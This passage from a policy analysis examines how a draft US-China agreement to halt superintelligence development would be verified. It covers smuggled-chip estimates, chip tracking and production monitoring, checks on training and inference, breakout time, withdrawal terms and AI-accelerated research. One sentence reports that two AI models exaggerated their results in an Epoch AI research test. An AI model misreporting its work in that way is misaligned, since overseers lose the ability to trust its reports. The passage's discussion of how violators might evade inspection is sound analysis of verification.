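Epoch AI's interval is 211,000 to about 1.1 million individual chips, close to the range in the MIRI report. The MIRI range looks somewhat low when measured by computing capacity, because smugglers had moved on to newer chips that are faster than the H100. Epoch AI's interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. The researchers' central guess was a quarter, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and they thought anything from 10% to 80% was plausible. The two methods aren't fully independent, since some of the same chips may appear in both.

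Two cases account for most of the alleged total. American prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of NVIDIA hardware to a company that passed it on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Most of these allegations haven't been proved in court, but trade statistics suggest a similar pattern. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

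These cases are a problem for the authors' plan to use sales records. The authors argue that even a secret government project would probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That may be true, but the records in the Megaspeed case showed only that chips were missing, not where they had gone.

The agreement would change the incentives, however. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so their owners have mainly had to hide them from American officials. Under Article V the Chinese government would have to find them itself, and its police could question dealers and search buildings. Convincing the Americans that the search was complete would be harder. Epoch AI's estimate is consistent with either 500,000 or a million smuggled H100-equivalents, so China could declare 500,000 while another 500,000 stayed hidden. Any thousand of those hidden chips could exceed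 the Strict Threshold in 12 days.

China could veto a short-notice inspection, so American inspectors couldn't count on searching the places they suspected. The United States could likewise veto a short-notice Chinese inspection of a hidden American site.

### Easier ways to keep track

Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips need tracking, even though it would be simpler to track only new ones and sales are growing so fast that today's chips will soon be a small part of the total. They say the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share. If 1% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025 went unmonitored, it would amount to 200,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^24 operations in about an hour and a half. Ignoring old chips would be less risky later in a long halt, as they wore out and their owners could no longer replace them in secret, but a violator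 would have the most working chips to choose from in the first years.

Voluntary declaration would be easier to negotiate, and the authors' staged plan begins with it. They don't think it can be enough by itself, because some owners would refuse and each government would assume that the other was hiding something. In August 2026, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposed placing inspectors alongside the staff of AI laboratories and data centres, with the power to question employees and examine equipment. This needs no new technology, and because five companies hold so much of the capacity, it would cover a large part of the world's training. But inspectors can only work in places they know about, so someone would still have to look for unknown sites.

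Remote monitoring could in principle make consolidation unnecessary, because chips with suitable built-in mechanisms could transmit their location or activity from wherever their owners kept them. Existing chips have some of the necessary security features, but not the software. Manufacturers could supply it in an update, perhaps bundled with essential security fixes, but owners could decline to install it. Scher and colleagues rate this kind of tracking as only somewhat useful, and only for clusters of about 100 chips or fewer. They also doubt that the security of current chips would withstand an attack by a government.

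For stronger mechanisms, Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, who estimated that it would take two to five years to develop ideal protections against a capable state that would try to break them in secret but would face serious consequences if caught. Weaker versions might be ready within months. Scher and colleagues kept the two-to-five-year estimate in late 2025 because they knew of no significant progress since the report. Governments still seem to be at an early stage. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, was recommending that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification.

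The protections would then have to be added to chips. Aarne and his co-authors thought producing new chips with the features built in might take four years. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could retrofit old ones in one to two years, provided that the authorities were already tracking them. If serious development began at the end of 2026, retrofitted chips would be ready for remote monitoring between about the end of 2029 and the end of 2033. Engineers could retrofit only the chips they could find, so the search would still be necessary even if remote monitoring eventually replaced consolidation.

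## Monitoring chip production and chip use

Factories keep making AI chips, so even a complete register of existing chips would soon be out of date. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory through testing, packaging and assembly, until its owner installed it in a declared facility. They would monitor the production of logic chips, which do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that supplies them with data. Any factory that inspectors can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until the Coalition Technical Body accepted arrangements for monitoring it.

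The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent. For thirteen years it let inspectors at the gates of former missile plants weigh, or sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. A chip's capabilities are harder to judge from the outside. But Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily distinguish today's AI chips from the phone chips made in similar factories, because AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

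Article VI also controls sales and transfers. It treats any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process as advanced, which includes many chips unrelated to AI.

| Goods | Within or between member states | To anyone outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Unanimous approval by the Executive Council | Presumption of denial |
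| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | No restriction | Only with authorisation and tracking |

The rules are stricter for chip-making equipment than for AI chips because the chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. States outside the agreement could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though members could also cut off that access. Access to chips is meant to be a reason to join.

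The unanimity rule applies to deliveries within a country as well as across borders. China could block the delivery of a chipmaking machine to a factory in Arizona, and the United States could stop a Chinese toolmaker from supplying a Chinese factory. Together with the ban on research into better chips, this could keep both industries near their current levels, with the American industry well ahead. China would probably accept this only if it feared ASI more than it resented being behind.

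The Executive Council may also cap annual production, leaving enough to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses. Either founder could veto a cap, but if adopted it could be severe. If chips last four years, replacing the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would take 5 million a year. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026.

### A narrow supply chain

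The plan to monitor production relies on the small number of companies that can make AI chips. NVIDIA designs most of them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three of its plants run the process that most AI chips use. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Scher and colleagues would start by monitoring HBM, logic chips, the later stages of assembly and the supply of EUV machines.

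NVIDIA's position has weakened as Google and others have designed their own chips. But TSMC makes Google's chips too, so concentration in manufacturing matters more to inspectors than concentration in design.

It also makes Taiwan essential to the agreement, although China claims the island and would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept chip monitoring in the same way it accepts nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

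China's own chip industry would be harder to monitor. Abecassis and his coauthors acknowledged in 2025 that it was emerging and already produced some notable AI chips. Huawei designs such chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made them without EUV machines. Inspectors who watched only TSMC and ASML would miss these chips, so they would also need access to factories in China. China would have to grant that access as a founding member, and chip factories are large, expensive and hard to hide.

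Chinese production still appears to be a small part of the world total. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a third of them smuggled. Chips made in China therefore made up at most 1.3 million, or about 7% of the world's capacity, and probably fewer, because the chips that weren't smuggled include foreign ones bought legally. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts US computing power at ten times China's, with the lead growing. Both sources estimate what each country already has, so they don't show how quickly Chinese factories were adding chips in 2026.

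A small share isn't reassuring, since the authors argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips. If China diverted 13,000 H100-equivalents, 1% of that upper limit, those chips could be used to pass the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day. Monitoring of Chinese factories would have to be nearly as thorough as that of TSMC, even though they produce far less.

### Checking what the chips do

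Once chips are in a declared facility, Article VII requires continuous checks on how their owners use them. Inspectors may work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators may have to declare what they have run on their chips, and inspectors may rerun some of it. The draft also allows on-chip mechanisms, including a remote off switch, once they are secure enough.

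*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could immediately start using the simplest of these methods, counting chips and setting up cameras. But cameras mainly show that the chips haven't left the building, because a chip looks the same whether it is running a model for customers or training a new one.

Measurements from outside the chips can help distinguish training from inference. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while inference load rises and falls with demand. Inspectors can also check the operator's declarations by rerunning jobs. The operator records the code, inputs and outputs of each job, and inspectors repeat a random sample on chips they trust and compare the results. A match shows that the operator declared the sampled job truthfully, but not that it declared every job. Inspectors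 would need power and network readings to account for the rest of the chips' time.

The Coalition Technical Body could also make forbidden training impractical by slowing the connections between chips. In a typical large training run, each group of chips processes a different batch of data and calculates corrections to the model's parameters. The groups then combine their corrections before the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of corrections takes up 200 gigabytes. The draft doesn't set a speed limit, but at 25 gigabits per second, the figure it uses to define a cluster, sending one set would take 64 seconds. Over 100,000 steps, the groups would spend 74 days exchanging corrections.

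Inference needs much less communication than training. A group of chips that holds a complete copy of the model can answer a question without exchanging data with other groups, and a thousand-word answer is only a few kilobytes of text. Inspectors could therefore leave fast links within each group, where a large model needs them, and permit only slow links between groups.

Scher and colleagues make this argument only for the algorithms of 2025. Developers can compress the corrections or exchange them less often, which is one reason the draft restricts research on training across scattered sites. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but inspectors who relied on network traffic alone could mistake much of it for ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer then adjusts the model's parameters according to how well each attempt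 did. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computation.

If inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Scher and colleagues expect that, until remote monitoring matures, chips will have to be either monitored continuously on site or shut down. Private businesses already face such close supervision in the nuclear industry, where the American regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant.

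The rules are more flexible for military and intelligence sites, where foreign inspectors may get less physical access and rely more on automated checks. Few governments would sign without an exception like this. But the paper lists military facilities among the places where rivals find it hard to gather intelligence, so the agreement could give inspectors less access to the sites where a government would be most likely to cheat.

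### How much warning to insist on

Monitoring is useful only if other states have time to respond to a violation. Breakout time, which is how long an actor would take to build ASI after deciding to defy the agreement, could be short while large data centres exist. On the authors' assumptions about chip speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of recent frontier models, in 12 days. A government that expelled inspectors from a site of that size could finish such a run before diplomats had accomplished much. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce ASI, and a violator might need many attempts.

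A stricter agreement would require destroying the chips, closing the factories, or both. Scher and colleagues raise this alternative as an objection to their own plan, and estimate that a violator might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. Building a chip industry is slow and hard to hide, so other states would have years to intervene. If the factories also closed, a ban on production alone would have a similar effect more gradually, as existing chips wore out.

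They nevertheless decided to keep the chips, because the world would continue to benefit from existing AI and states would have a reason to join. They don't think the extra warning time clearly justifies shutting off all AI chips, because they think monitoring is feasible and that governments alarmed enough to sign would also enforce the rules. They would consider banning new chips if monitoring production or preventing smuggling proved infeasible.

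Destroying chips also works less well if some stay hidden. A state with 10,000 secret chips could start a training run without first rebuilding a chip industry, while its rivals would have already destroyed their chips. Better algorithms would shorten the warning time too, because a violator would need fewer chips.

The stricter plan is nonetheless safer against open defiance. Under the authors' plan, the other founder would have to notice the violation, decide what to do and disable the data centre, possibly within days. The stricter plan would give it years to respond to a state that had no hidden chips. The choice therefore depends on whether the United States and China would attack each other's data centres at short notice. The authors are optimistic about enforcement against "rogue states", but either founder would be much harder to coerce than a rogue state.

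### The price of leaving

Article XV is meant to prevent a state from breaking out by withdrawing legally. During its twelve months' notice, a withdrawing state must help the others certify that it won't be able to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must send its covered chip clusters and equipment for making advanced chips to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. After withdrawing, it would remain subject to Protective Actions, including military force.

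These terms are harsh because the draft defines advanced chips so broadly that a departing country would lose factories that make chips for phones and cars as well as for AI. That would discourage countries from withdrawing, but it might also discourage them from signing. Smaller states might comply under pressure, but the United States or China probably wouldn't, especially if it was leaving to build ASI. Nothing in Article XV suspends a departing founder's veto over where its equipment goes.

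North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is to deter withdrawal. They describe three stronger options, none of them in the draft:

- American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's clusters.
- New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working.
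- Countries could put important data centres on the territory of third parties, which could seize or destroy them.

These measures wouldn't need the departing state's cooperation. But each founder would depend on its main rival, or on a third country, for computing that its economy and perhaps its armed forces relied on. Hackers could also target a switch. The paper's minimal terms are easier to accept, but they offer little protection against a founder that decides to ignore them.

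### When watching training isn't enough

Article VII is designed mainly to detect the training of new models. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models "don't obviously seem capable enough" to bring ASI much closer just by running. They warned that monitoring would become harder, more expensive or even impossible if models gained that ability before an agreement took effect. By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial amount of AI research.

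OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much of this work the company's agents can do. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest users' bills at up to $23,000.

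In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a harder test, in which a model had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the model had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both models exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

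The two results are compatible because OpenAI counted short tasks that people had chosen and defined, while Epoch AI tested whether a model could carry out a project and find a new idea by itself. Epoch AI's evidence is narrower, since it covers a single invention. Together, the results suggest that in the autumn of 2026 AI could do much of the routine work of research but couldn't replace researchers.

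The agreement would be in trouble well before AI could replace human researchers, because a model can bring ASI closer by making them faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much this was happening at Anthropic, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its November report. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation. Her reading of the report, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), is that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently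 meet" that threshold.

The paper's judgement of August 2025 is therefore out of date. A secret project would not necessarily advance as quickly as Anthropic, which has vast numbers of chips for experiments and can train a larger model whenever it finds a better method. The agreement would deny a violator both advantages. But existing models would remain legal, so if a halt began now, researchers would have AI assistants much more useful than the paper assumed.

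AI assistants would reduce the time gained by restricting research. If a ban left a tenth of the research going, which is the top of Scher's range, and AI doubled the output of the remaining researchers, five years of algorithmic progress would take twenty-five years instead of fifty. If AI multiplied their output by ten, the ban would gain no time. Violators would also be harder to catch, because a project that used agents in place of staff would have fewer people who could reveal it.

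MIRI's May 2026 summary of Article VII says that facilities must confirm their chips aren't being used for prohibited training or research. Inspectors would find the research much harder to check. Slowing the links between chips wouldn't help, because an agent that designs a better training method is only running inference, and much of its work would look like ordinary programming. To tell the difference, somebody would have to examine what users ask for, but the draft would also keep inspectors away from private data and military secrets they don't need to see. AI companies already screen for requests about biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive that screening is.

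The inspectors that AI Frontiers proposes placing in laboratories could ask staff what the agents were working on. A secret team might also be detected through its spending on AI. Fifty researchers who each used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher would spend $120,000 a day at list prices, which a supplier at a declared facility ought to notice. The team could avoid the supplier by running a published model on 16 undeclared chips, but those chips could do only a limited amount of work.

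The Coalition Technical Body could perhaps use its power to restrict how chips operate to prevent declared sites from running the models most useful for research. Otherwise, Article VII would require chips to be switched off whenever inspectors can't rule out prohibited use. Applied strictly to inference, that rule could shut down many of the services that keeping the chips was meant to preserve.
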